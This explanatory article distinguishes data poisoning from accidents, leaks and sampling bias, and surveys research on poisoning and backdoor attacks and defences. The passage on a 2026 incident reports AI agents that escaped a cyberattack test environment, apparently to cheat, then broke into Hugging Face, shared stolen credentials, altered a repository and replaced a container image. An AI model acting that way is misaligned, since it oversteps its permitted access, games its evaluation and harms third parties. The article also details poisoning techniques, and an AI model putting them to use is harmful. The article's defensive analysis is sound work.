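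Accidental changes can be abrupt too. The same part of the guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres among the causes of drift, which would multiply every new value by about 1.6 overnight. It also mentions company mergers, after which staff may start using data in ways that a security system mistakes for a threat. At the lender, a software update that swapped the codes for "repaid" and "defaulted" would immediately reverse every new label. For text and pictures collected from the web, a sudden change is even weaker evidence of an attack, because a page's owner may change it by almost any amount between two visits.

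Even if attacks are more likely than accidents to cause an abrupt change, as the rule assumes, most abrupt changes may still be accidents. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 1,000 data problems are attacks, and that 60% of attacks and 10% of accidents cause an abrupt change. There would be 12 abrupt attacks and 98 abrupt accidents, so seeing an abrupt change would raise the probability of an attack from 2% to only about 11%. If attackers learned of the rule and made just 5% of their attacks abrupt, there would be one abrupt attack for every 98 abrupt accidents, and seeing an abrupt change would lower the probability of an attack to about 1%.

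Well before NSA published its rule, researchers showed that attackers could work slowly. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a program that monitors traffic on a large computer network. The program uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. It takes a list y of the traffic volumes on every link, finds Py, the part of y that lies along those directions, and raises an alarm when the size of the remainder, ‖y − Py‖, is too large.

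The attacker in this study controlled one entry point to the network and wanted to flood a route with traffic later without setting off the alarm. While the program was learning, the attacker sent fluctuating junk traffic along that route, so the program came to treat large fluctuations there as normal. The researchers tested this on traffic data recorded every five minutes from Abilene, a network with 12 entry points.

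The program missed 4% of the floods when it had learned from clean data. It missed 24% after a week in which the attacker increased traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 10%. It missed half when the attacker instead increased traffic more slowly, by 5% a week over three weeks, which the researchers called the "Boiling Frog" strategy. A related paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that the slow approach needed much less junk traffic and took only moderately longer.

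Screening out abrupt changes can also push attackers towards gradual ones. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes that an operator retrains its detector only on readings that raised no alert. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a false water level has to shift what the detector treats as normal in small steps, because submitting that level at once would raise an alert. This makes the attack harder, but it also means that any poison in the training data has already passed the test for abruptness, so a gradual change is not evidence against an attack.

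How far a patient attacker can get depends on how much of the data they control. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines detectors that keep a running average of normal data and reject anything too far from it. It proves that an unconstrained attacker can poison such a detector effectively, but that a defender can make poisoning "arbitrarily difficult". The constraints it considers include limits on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the detector's false alarm rate.

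A simple case shows why the share matters. Suppose genuine values average zero, the detector accepts anything within a distance r of its current average c, and the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the incoming data. The attacker always submits values just inside the edge, at c + r, which pulls the average up. The genuine values pull it back towards zero. The two pulls balance when νr = (1 − ν)c, or

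c = νr / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data cannot move the average by more than about 0.05r, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 50% can move it by r. The detector then starts to reject genuine values, so those values no longer pull the average back, but the false alarms may alert the operator.

Defenders increasingly use machine-learning tools to detect drift, and an attacker could target these tools too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study poisoning and evasion attacks on malware drift detectors, both alone and combined with the classifiers they are meant to protect. They note that researchers already knew both kinds of attack could fool the classifiers, but not how the attacks would affect the combination.

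### A planted trigger and a natural one

Statisticians can often find planted records if they know what genuine ones look like. If people's heights follow a known bell curve, a batch of records for people 2.5 metres tall will stand out. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't work for backdoors in image classifiers, because nobody has a comparable description of how genuine photographs are distributed. Without one, the defender can't calculate the P(D | accident) term in Bayes' rule.

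They made the point with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The altered pictures were plausible and still correctly labelled, but a model trained on them tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat appeared in them.

The second demonstration used unaltered training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object could make an ordinary model label the picture "tennis ball". By most definitions this is a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Other researchers had found that adding antlers to pictures in CIFAR-10 makes models more likely to label them "deer".

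A program that flags every small pattern with a large effect on predictions would therefore flag the tennis balls along with any planted trigger, while one that accepts natural-looking objects would accept the hats. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors depends on an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and they identify the assumptions behind several existing defences.

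| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A natural-looking trigger, such as a hat, may not fit |
| Learning from poisoned examples doesn't make the model more accurate on clean ones | Some correctly labelled poison does make it more accurate |
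| A model can do well using only features that appear in many examples | Many useful features appear in only a few |

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that an example either has or lacks, such as cat's ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, when exactly k of the training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

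s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's performance on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Adding another picture with grass in it changes little. The assumption is that at some point the trigger is stronger, by at least a fixed margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

The argument for this assumption is that a backdoor trigger must have little effect on a model trained without poisoned examples, or the model would already be compromised. The trigger must have a large effect when all the poisoned examples are included, or the attack has failed. The score therefore has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, so a defender would have no reason to worry more about the planted one.

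To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the predictions for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another, removed the 10% of the data that appeared most often in these groups, and trained again.

They tested eight attacks, which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the pictures. Before cleaning, the models' accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. After cleaning, it ranged from 83% to 85%, about the same as on ordinary pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

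The assumption failed once, in one of the attacks that poisoned 5% of the pictures. Half of the poison was enough to teach the model the trigger, and adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The trigger stood out only when the researchers used smaller samples, with 30% of the data. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better than theirs against six of the attacks. Against one of the other two, it left accuracy on triggered pictures at 71%.

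Even when the method works, it identifies an influential feature without showing that an attacker put it there. It would also remove 10% of a dataset that nobody had tampered with. Losing that data may be acceptable if the model is safer, but a defender could not use the removed pictures as evidence that somebody had planted them. Few developers could afford to train 100,000 copies of anything much larger than a CIFAR-10 classifier.

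More recent work on language models is less encouraging. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report data poisoning that survived 11 data-level defences, including a filter given a full description of the attack. One of the 11 was a control that removed records at random, and another did stop the attack for one of its four targets. The researchers thought the poisoned records looked harmless but didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot them.

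### What a few verified examples add

A defender who already knows that certain records are poisoned can do much better. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) gave their program 22 pictures from a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10, of which 20 were known to be clean (two from each class) and two were known to be poisoned. The attacks were clean-label, meaning that the attacker alters pictures slightly and leaves their correct labels in place.

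People are bad at spotting poisoned pictures whose labels haven't been changed. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of these poisons. Such mistakes can ruin defences that rely on a set of supposedly clean examples. One such defence performed worse than random selection with a single poisoned picture among 100 trusted ones.

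SAGE first learns to judge how similar pictures are from a separate dataset, so it doesn't have to learn this from the 22 examples. It then gives every unverified picture i a score:

gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ × sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × sim(i, j))

The sums run over the 22 verified pictures. For each verified picture j, gⱼ is 1 if the picture is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim(i, j) is its similarity to picture i, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. The score is the share of verified pictures that are poisoned, weighted by their similarity to picture i. SAGE removes picture i if its score is at least 0.5.

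As an invented example, suppose τ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. The two poisoned examples then have about two-thirds of the weight, and SAGE removes the picture. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.8, the score would be about 0.42 and SAGE would keep the picture.

Against attacks meant to make a model misclassify one particular picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average and cut the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 5%. It removed up to 2% of the training set, and between 35% and 51% of the pictures it removed were clean. Poison made up 1% of the data, so a flag from SAGE raised the probability that a picture was poisoned from 1% to between 49% and 65%. That is a strong reason to investigate a flagged picture, but it doesn't prove that the picture was poisoned.

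SAGE was less effective in other tests. Backdoor attacks that worked on about 90% to 94% of test pictures still worked on 13% to 46% after SAGE cleaned the data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons, but that was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. An attacker who knew about SAGE could also try to make the poisons less similar to one another.

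Sampling bias can affect the verified examples too. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures, several times as many as with balanced classes. The balance between classes mattered more than the number of verified clean pictures.

SAGE doesn't get around the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, because somebody has to establish that two pictures are poisoned before the program can compare suspicious pictures with them. Han and colleagues suggest that forensic experts or people investigating an incident could do this. The program can then extend their finding to hundreds of other pictures.

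### The dispute over the Pravda network

Observers of the pro-Russian Pravda network cannot see chatbots' training data, so they have to infer an attack from what the chatbots say. The network spreads propaganda through many websites and social media accounts. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, believes that the network deliberately seeds chatbots with false claims. A 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* attributes chatbots' use of such material mainly to a lack of good sources on some topics.

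The trade news site ExecutiveGov discusses the network in an article on data poisoning. The article mentions a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that described a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. It also mentions follow-up research by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, which found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

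NewsGuard mainly describes what the network wants, while the HKS study mainly explains why chatbots repeat its claims, so the two disagree less than they may seem to. A publisher can intend to influence chatbots but succeed only on subjects that few others have written about. If nine of the ten pages about an obscure rumour belong to the network, a chatbot that searches the web will probably find one of them, whether the network wrote them for machines or for people.

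The choice of questions therefore strongly affects any measurement. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot repeats a false claim in 30% of its answers on topics with few good sources and in 2% of its answers on other topics. An audit that asked only about topics with few good sources would report 30%. If only one in ten questions were about those topics, the audit would report 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. Both audits would be accurate, but no one could tell from either rate whether anyone had tried to manipulate the chatbot. Wording can matter too, since a question that assumes a false claim is true may get a different answer from one that asks whether it is true.

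A chatbot can repeat the network's claims because a developer trained it on them or because it has just looked them up. Only the training could be data poisoning as defined here. A citation to one of the network's sites usually suggests that the chatbot looked the claims up, because chatbots typically cite pages they retrieved while answering. An auditor could test this by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the false claims disappeared, retrieval would be the likely cause. If they remained, the model probably learned them in training, though perhaps from another site that had repeated them.

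### Evidence from outside the data

A defender usually needs records about a dataset, as well as the data, to find out who changed it and why. The NSA recommends a provenance database that lets people add entries but not remove them. Whoever revises the data signs the change cryptographically, so nobody can alter the records unnoticed and the defender can trace a malicious change to its source.

Such an edit log could settle the case of the 510 wrong labels. If all of them changed within a second of a software update, along with thousands of labels in other files, the update almost certainly caused the errors. If one employee's account changed them over several evenings, and changed only defaults in one region, faulty software is a very poor explanation. Because D in Bayes' rule now includes the log, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1.

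However, someone who stole the password may have used the account in the log. The account's history can help show who used it, for example through a login from an unfamiliar place or the same employee's later approval of loans to people who benefited from the false labels. On a public site such as Wikipedia, an account that makes its only edits just before each snapshot is more suspicious than one with years of varied work. These patterns don't prove intent, because new editors also have short edit histories.

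Domain records can show when a website changed hands and sometimes who bought it. If one buyer acquires many expired domains from the same image dataset and then replaces the pictures, it is hard to find an innocent explanation. A single purchase is much weaker evidence of an attack, as with the speculator in Carlini and colleagues' study who was only showing advertisements. For the Pravda network, shared ownership could show that the sites work together, but not whether they are aimed at chatbots or at human readers. To find out whether a model learned from the sites, an investigator would need the developer's record of which pages it collected and kept.

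Some attacks leave little trace in an edit log. If the bribed clerk throws away defaults before anyone enters them, the file contains only genuine records and the log shows no deletions, just as it would for adversarial sampling by an insider. The lender would have to compare the file with something the clerk doesn't control, such as the bank's record of missed payments. If a fraudster submits invented loans through a branch's normal application process, they will appear in the log as ordinary entries. The lender could expose them only by checking whether the borrowers exist.

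## How one kind of incident leads to another

Suppose an employee of the lender accidentally publishes a password, which is a data leak. A thief uses the password to copy the loan file, which is a data breach, and adds false loans to the file, which is data poisoning. Each category describes a different act, so one incident can include several. An investigator who stopped after finding one could miss the others.

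### From a leak to poisoning

In June 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft had exposed 38 terabytes of private files while sharing AI models for image recognition. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (2023), a research team had posted a download link on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The link should have opened only the models, but it opened the whole storage account. The private files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

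The link also let anyone overwrite or delete the files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models, and that the code would have run on the computers of people who downloaded them. That would be tampering with finished models rather than data poisoning, but the same permission covered any training data in the account.

Microsoft (2023) reported that it disabled the link two days after hearing from Wiz and that the leak exposed no customer data. In the same report, Microsoft didn't mention whether anyone had checked the stored files for changes.

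A leaked password or access token can also let outsiders change data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, issues tokens that work like passwords for programs. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported finding 1,681 valid tokens that people had left in public files on Hugging Face and GitHub. The tokens of 655 users gave write access, 77 of them to organisations' accounts. Lanyado could have used them to change 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

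Lanyado confirmed the access by creating an empty model page in an account belonging to Meta. Many of the owners cancelled their tokens the day he contacted them. He showed that an attacker could have poisoned widely used datasets, but he did not report that anyone had.

An exposed file needs a different investigation if outsiders could change it as well as read it. If they could only read the lender's file, the lender has to find out who opened it and which borrowers to warn, but it has no reason to doubt its model. If they could also change the file, the lender also has to find out whether anyone altered any records and whether it has trained a model on the altered ones.

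Reading and writing also leave different traces. Copying a file doesn't change it, so an investigator needs access logs or other outside evidence to detect the copying. Altering a file makes it differ from older copies, so comparing them can reveal the change even without logs.

Microsoft's link was public for almost three years. Wiz notes that Azure, the storage service involved, keeps summary records of activity for up to 93 days by default. An investigator with only those records couldn't tell who had read the files in 2021, but could check the models for changes by comparing them with any copies Microsoft had kept elsewhere since 2020.

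Comparing the current file with an old copy may not reveal tampering. An attacker could alter a dataset, wait for a developer to download it, and then restore the original, leaving the change only in the developer's copy. A backup made while the dataset was exposed is also unreliable for comparison, because the attacker may have altered the file before the backup.

### From a breach to possible poisoning

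In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained read and write access. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when they escaped the test environment. They seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents had inferred the site might host the test's solutions. That would give them a reason to read data but no obvious reason to poison any.

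Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August, added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, rows from private datasets and some private archives, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The agents had also copied some private data into public datasets on the site, so the breach exposed data to other people as well.

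The agents altered one private code repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI, the change never reached a release or the company's live systems.

To reconstruct what had happened, Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It said it had verified that its published software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) were clean. It said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications. This second statement is weaker because its value depends on how thorough the search was, and Hugging Face didn't explain how it had checked the datasets. In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies'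 networks.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, recommends reporting access, modification and publication in separate sentences. For the code, these would say that the agents gained write access, that they changed a private repository, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released. An assurance that the software was safe would leave out the first two facts.

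Exposed credentials were still a problem almost three years after Lanyado's search. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. A dataset edit made with a stolen token may look like the owner's own work. Checking Hugging Face's servers for intruders might not reveal it, so owners would need to look for edits they didn't make. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

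The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. One agent replaced a trusted container image in a local store with its own version, and the damage depended on whether anyone used it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other task had loaded or run the image. OpenAI calls this poisoning, but the image was software, not training data.

### From poisoning to a leak

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed that poisoning can make a model reveal more about other people's data. Their attacker adds records to a training set once, can't read the other records, and can later only query the finished model. The attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, which is called membership inference.

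The lender's model normally reveals almost nothing about individual borrowers, but poisoning its training data could make it reveal whether a particular loan is in the file. Suppose a region has 600 defaults and 400 repayments, not counting one repaid loan that may or may not be in the file, and the model predicts "defaulted" when the totals are tied. A fraudster who knows these counts adds 200 invented repayments, making the totals equal. The model then predicts "repaid" if the loan is in the file, because repayments lead by 601 to 600, and "defaulted" if it isn't, so the fraudster can find out with one query.

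Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that label each case by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. The attacker can infer with 100% accuracy whether a target record was in the training data by making that record the tie-breaker.

Neural networks don't have such exact ties, so the researchers instead increased the target's influence by adding copies of it, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label from these copies, which makes the correctly labelled original, if present, an outlier with a large effect. Adding correctly labelled copies would be counterproductive, because the model would learn the right label with or without the original.

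Researchers used the CIFAR-10 image dataset to test whether poisoning could reveal that a model had trained on a particular picture. In one example, an ordinary model's confidence that a picture showed a ship was at least 99.98%, whether or not the model had trained on that picture. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies of the picture to the training data, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the original and between 0% and 2.4% for those that hadn't. Confidence above 2.4% therefore indicated that the original was in the training set.

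The main experiment used 250 randomly chosen pictures as targets and 128 models, each trained on the poison and a random half of the 50,000 training pictures. The membership test was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the pictures that were not in a model's training set. Without poisoning, the test identified 7% of the targets that were in the training set, compared with 59% when eight mislabelled copies of each target were added.

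Eight copies of one target are about 0.03% of the 25,000 clean pictures that each model trained on. But the researchers attacked all 250 targets at once to save computing time, adding as many as 4,000 mislabelled pictures, and the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. The combined poison doesn't seem to explain the leakage, because membership inference worked no better on untargeted pictures, and a repeat with only 50 targets gave similar results.

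The rise from 7% to 59% matters most when few of the people being tested are in the data. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, only one of whom took part in a medical study, and the rates are the same as for the pictures. The test would wrongly flag about one person on average. A flagged person would have about a 7% chance of being the participant without poisoning, and about a 37% chance with it.

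Poisoning had the largest effect on typical examples, which are usually the hardest to identify as training data. Among the 5% of pictures that were safest from membership inference before poisoning, adding four mislabelled copies of each picture raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning added little risk for unusual pictures because the test already identified 73% of the most vulnerable ones. An ordinary record may therefore not be safe if an attacker can target it.

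An attacker who controls half the data can expose everyone else's records without choosing targets. This could happen if two hospitals train a model together using cryptography to hide their patients' records from each other. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, the attacker gave its whole half of the data a single label. It could then identify half of the other party's pictures that were in the training set while wrongly flagging 3% of those that weren't, compared with 24% without poisoning. Cryptography doesn't prevent this even when it works perfectly, because the dishonest hospital follows the procedure but chooses bad data.

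Poisoning can also help an attacker extract text from a model's training data. In one experiment, researchers planted a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text. Poisoning 64 sentences reduced the typical number of guesses needed to find the secret from 9,018 to 230.

Later research has examined other ways to set up such attacks. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that outsiders can rarely write to the private data that developers use for fine-tuning. It describes an alternative called a privacy backdoor, in which the attacker alters a model's parameters before publishing it. When a developer fine-tunes the altered model on private data, the finished model reveals more about which records the developer used. The attacker never changes the developer's data, so this isn't data poisoning as defined here.

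The survey's objection is weaker when a developer accepts data from the public. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) is about using poisoned contributions to extract proprietary data in that setting. Poisoning can also make membership inference less reliable, which is the subject of *What Really is a Member?* (2025). Tramèr and colleagues had already found that giving each copy of a target a different wrong label could make their test perform worse than it did without poisoning.

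### From poisoning to unfair decisions

An attacker can target a group of people so that the data look as if the group were simply under-represented. Chang and colleagues did this with adversarial sampling, which uses genuine records, but an attacker can also alter records or add false ones.

Suppose the lender predicts repayment separately for younger and older borrowers in one region. Of 100 younger borrowers, 60 repaid and 40 defaulted, so the model predicts "repaid" for that group. An attacker changes the recorded ages of 50 of the younger borrowers who repaid, which moves them into the older group. The younger group now has 10 repayments and 40 defaults, so the model predicts "defaulted". The lender starts refusing all younger applicants, including the 60% who would have repaid.

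A branch that failed to file 50 repayments by younger borrowers would leave the same records for that group as the attack would. An auditor who looked only at younger borrowers couldn't tell the two cases apart and might blame poor record-keeping. The auditor could detect the attack by checking the older group, which would have 50 extra repayments, or by comparing recorded ages with borrowers' identity documents.

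In Chang and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who only chose which genuine records to add widened the gap in error rates almost as much as one who could also flip those records' labels. The size of such a gap therefore doesn't show whether anyone falsified records.

### What an investigator should ask

After any incident, an investigator should ask who could read or write the data, when that access began, and which models have since been trained on the data. The answers determine what to check, even if the incident first looked like a simple leak.

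| What could outsiders do? | What does the investigator have to find out? | Where might the evidence be? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Who saw or copied them, and whom to warn | Access logs |
| Read and change the data | The same, and also whether any records changed and which models used them | Access logs, copies older than the exposure, and the files used for training |
| Only add data, for example through loan applications | Whether the new records are genuine and which models used them | Sources outside the file, such as proof that the borrowers exist |

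At the lender, the people who could write include branch clerks and loan applicants, as well as anyone who holds a stolen password.

The relevant period starts when access became possible, not when someone noticed it. Microsoft learned of its writable link in June 2023, but the link had been public since July 2020. A dataset may also have several such periods. OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face in May 2026, more than six weeks before the intrusion in July. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the two events, but someone who examined only the days of the intrusion would miss the earlier one.

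The dates affect which models are suspect. Suppose anyone could read and change the lender's file from 1 March to 20 June, and the lender trained new models on 1 February, 1 April and 1 July. It now finds 201 false loans in the file. These loans are missing from a backup made on 15 February but present in one made on 15 May.

The February model can't have learned from the false loans, because they arrived later. The July model did train on them, because closing the server beforehand hadn't removed them from the data. The April model may have trained on them too, but the backups don't show whether they arrived before or after 1 April. If the lender saved the exact file it used for training that day, it can check. Otherwise it has to treat the April model as suspect when deciding whether to retrain or return to the February version.

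The list of suspect models should include any model trained on another model's output. If the lender used the July model to label new records and then trained a second model on those labels, the false loans could affect the second model even if its own training file never contained them.

If a model was poisoned, the investigator also has to find out who could query it. The fraudster who added 200 repayments to create a tie did not open the lender's file, so the file's access logs would not show that the fraudster had learned whether a particular borrower was in it. The lender would need to check the log of queries to the model.

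## What each distinction implies for defence

The lender has to choose its defences before an incident happens, and most controls protect against only one or two of the four incidents. For example, encrypting the loan file makes its contents harder to steal, but doesn't reveal false loans or supply the records of a region whose branches never digitised their ledgers.

| Control | Effect on theft and exposure | Effect on poisoning | Effect on sampling bias |
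|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and limits on reading | Prevents most of it, unless the thief gets the key | Makes the attacker guess more | None |
| Limits on writing, signatures and hashes | None | Stop or reveal unauthorised changes, but not false records that arrive through an open channel | None |
| Provenance records | Little | Help to trace false records | Show which sources are missing |
| Representative collection and weighting | None | None, or worse, because weighting can amplify poison | Correct it if the lender can reach every group |
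| Filtering | None | Removes poison that stands out | Can make it worse |
| Many models that vote | None | Limits the effect of a few records | None |
| Differential privacy | Limits leakage through the model, but not theft of the file | Limits the effect of a few records | None, and small groups may get worse predictions |

### Limits on reading and writing

Encryption makes the file unreadable to anyone without the key. The NSA recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. It also recommends masking, which replaces personal details with realistic invented ones, so a thief who gets both the file and the key learns less about real borrowers.

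Neither measure stops a fraudster from submitting an invented loan through a branch. The lender would encrypt the false record along with the genuine ones, then decrypt them all for training. Secrecy only forces the fraudster to guess how many false loans to add.

Limits on write access address poisoning more directly. Branches have to add new loans, but they rarely need to change old ones. If the lender lets them add records but not edit or delete them, a thief with a branch's password can't relabel 510 existing loans. The thief can still add 201 invented ones.

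The lender can detect changes to stored data by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, on arrival with its hash before training. An attacker who could replace the stored hash could hide a change, so the NSA also recommends digital signatures, which nobody can produce without a secret key. It advises developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to stop training and audit the whole database.

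A matching hash proves only that the data haven't changed since somebody computed the original hash. If the fraudster's 201 loans were already in the file by then, the check will still pass. A signature identifies who vouched for the data, but that person may have been wrong or dishonest.

### Provenance and collection

Provenance records can help with both poisoning and sampling bias. A list of each branch's submissions would show that one region had sent nothing and that another had sent 201 loans in an afternoon, although the lender would still have to find out why. The NSA notes a similar limit to content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. They help people judge whether a picture is authentic, but can't establish on their own whether what it shows is true.

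Developers who collect web pages often have no trusted original to compare them with. The NSA suggests, for example, accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. But a propaganda network with enough sites could meet that condition, while accurate information about an obscure subject might not. The rule would then create sampling bias without stopping the poisoning.

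The lender can correct sampling bias by collecting records from the missing region and giving more weight to groups that are present but under-represented, but neither step shows whether the records are genuine.

### Filtering and dilution

After accepting data, the lender can still check it for poisoned records before training. Vassilev and colleagues describe several methods in their taxonomy for NIST (2025). One method leaves out any record that makes the model less accurate when added. Another, called trimmed loss, ignores the examples that the model fits worst. Filters tend to work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is small and well disguised.

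*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for collections of pictures with text. The filter looks for groups of examples that could teach a model the same false association, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated pictures. It ranks the examples on several measures of this kind and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of them, the attack had almost no effect on a model trained on the filtered data. But some attackers who knew how the filter worked could evade it, and it also removed examples from unpoisoned collections.

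When there are few poisoned examples, the NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber them. This can work for the lender's counting rule, but the 250-document study found it much less useful against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Letting many models vote

A defender can also limit the effect of poison that gets through. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each part and combined the models' predictions by vote.

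Suppose the lender trains 100 models this way. For one applicant, 70 predict "defaulted" and 30 predict "repaid", a gap of 40 votes. An inserted record goes into only one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst it switches that model's vote from "defaulted" to "repaid", which narrows the gap by two. After 19 insertions, "defaulted" still wins by at least 51 to 49, but a twentieth could produce a tie.

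In general, let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ the number for its rival. Let t be 1 if the rule for breaking ties favours the rival, and 0 otherwise. The number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the result is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With 70 votes against 30, the formula gives 19 if a tie would go to "repaid" and 20 if it would go to "defaulted". With more than two labels, the defender uses the rival label that gives the lowest number.

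The guarantee depends on how the lender divides the records. If it assigned them to the parts in turn, one record inserted at the top would move all the others to different parts and could affect every model. Levine and Feizi instead assigned each picture to a part by a calculation on the picture itself, so adding one picture couldn't move another. They also sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random choices in training, so the order in which the data arrive doesn't affect the result. This rules out attacks that only reorder the data.

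Altering a record counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting one record and inserting another, possibly in a different part. A guarantee against 19 changes therefore covers only nine altered records. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can assign records to parts without using the labels, and the guarantee then covers 19 changed labels.

The lender doesn't need a clean copy of its file to use this result. If models trained on a possibly poisoned file vote 70 to 30, models trained on the clean file would have reached the same decision, as long as the attacker made no more than 19 changes. But that decision may still be wrong. If a region is missing from the whole file, it is missing from every part, and all 100 models could make the same mistake.

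Voting can also greatly reduce accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi's system divided the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 among 50 models and correctly classified 70.16% of test pictures, while ordinary models in other studies exceeded 90%. For half of the test pictures, its prediction was correct and guaranteed to stay the same if up to nine training pictures were added or removed. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65%, and the guarantee for half of the pictures fell to five changes. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 44.52%.

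The loss of accuracy was much smaller on easier tasks and against weaker attackers. On MNIST's handwritten digits, 1,200 models reached 95.85% accuracy with a median guarantee of 448 changes. When the attacker could change only labels, all the models could safely learn general features from the whole set of unlabelled pictures. With this approach, 1,000 models reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a median guarantee of 392 changed labels.

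The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that a single record can switch any model's vote. Suppose the lender's region has 600 defaults and 400 repayments, each of 100 parts gets ten of these records at random, and ties go to "defaulted". About 83 models would vote "defaulted" and 17 "repaid", so the formula guarantees the result against 33 insertions. In practice the fraudster would need about 62, because many models need three or more false records to switch. In this example, dividing the data makes the lender easier to attack, since the fraudster would need 201 false records if the lender trained one model on the whole file.

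Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a similar effect in neural networks. They calculated how many labels would have to change to switch each model's vote, then found the fewest changes that would reverse the overall result. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 changed labels for a group of ten models and 173 for a group of 1,000. In several other tests, a single model trained on all the data had a stronger guarantee than a group. These calculations cover only changes to labels and are exact only for networks of infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting as the state of the art against poisoning in general.

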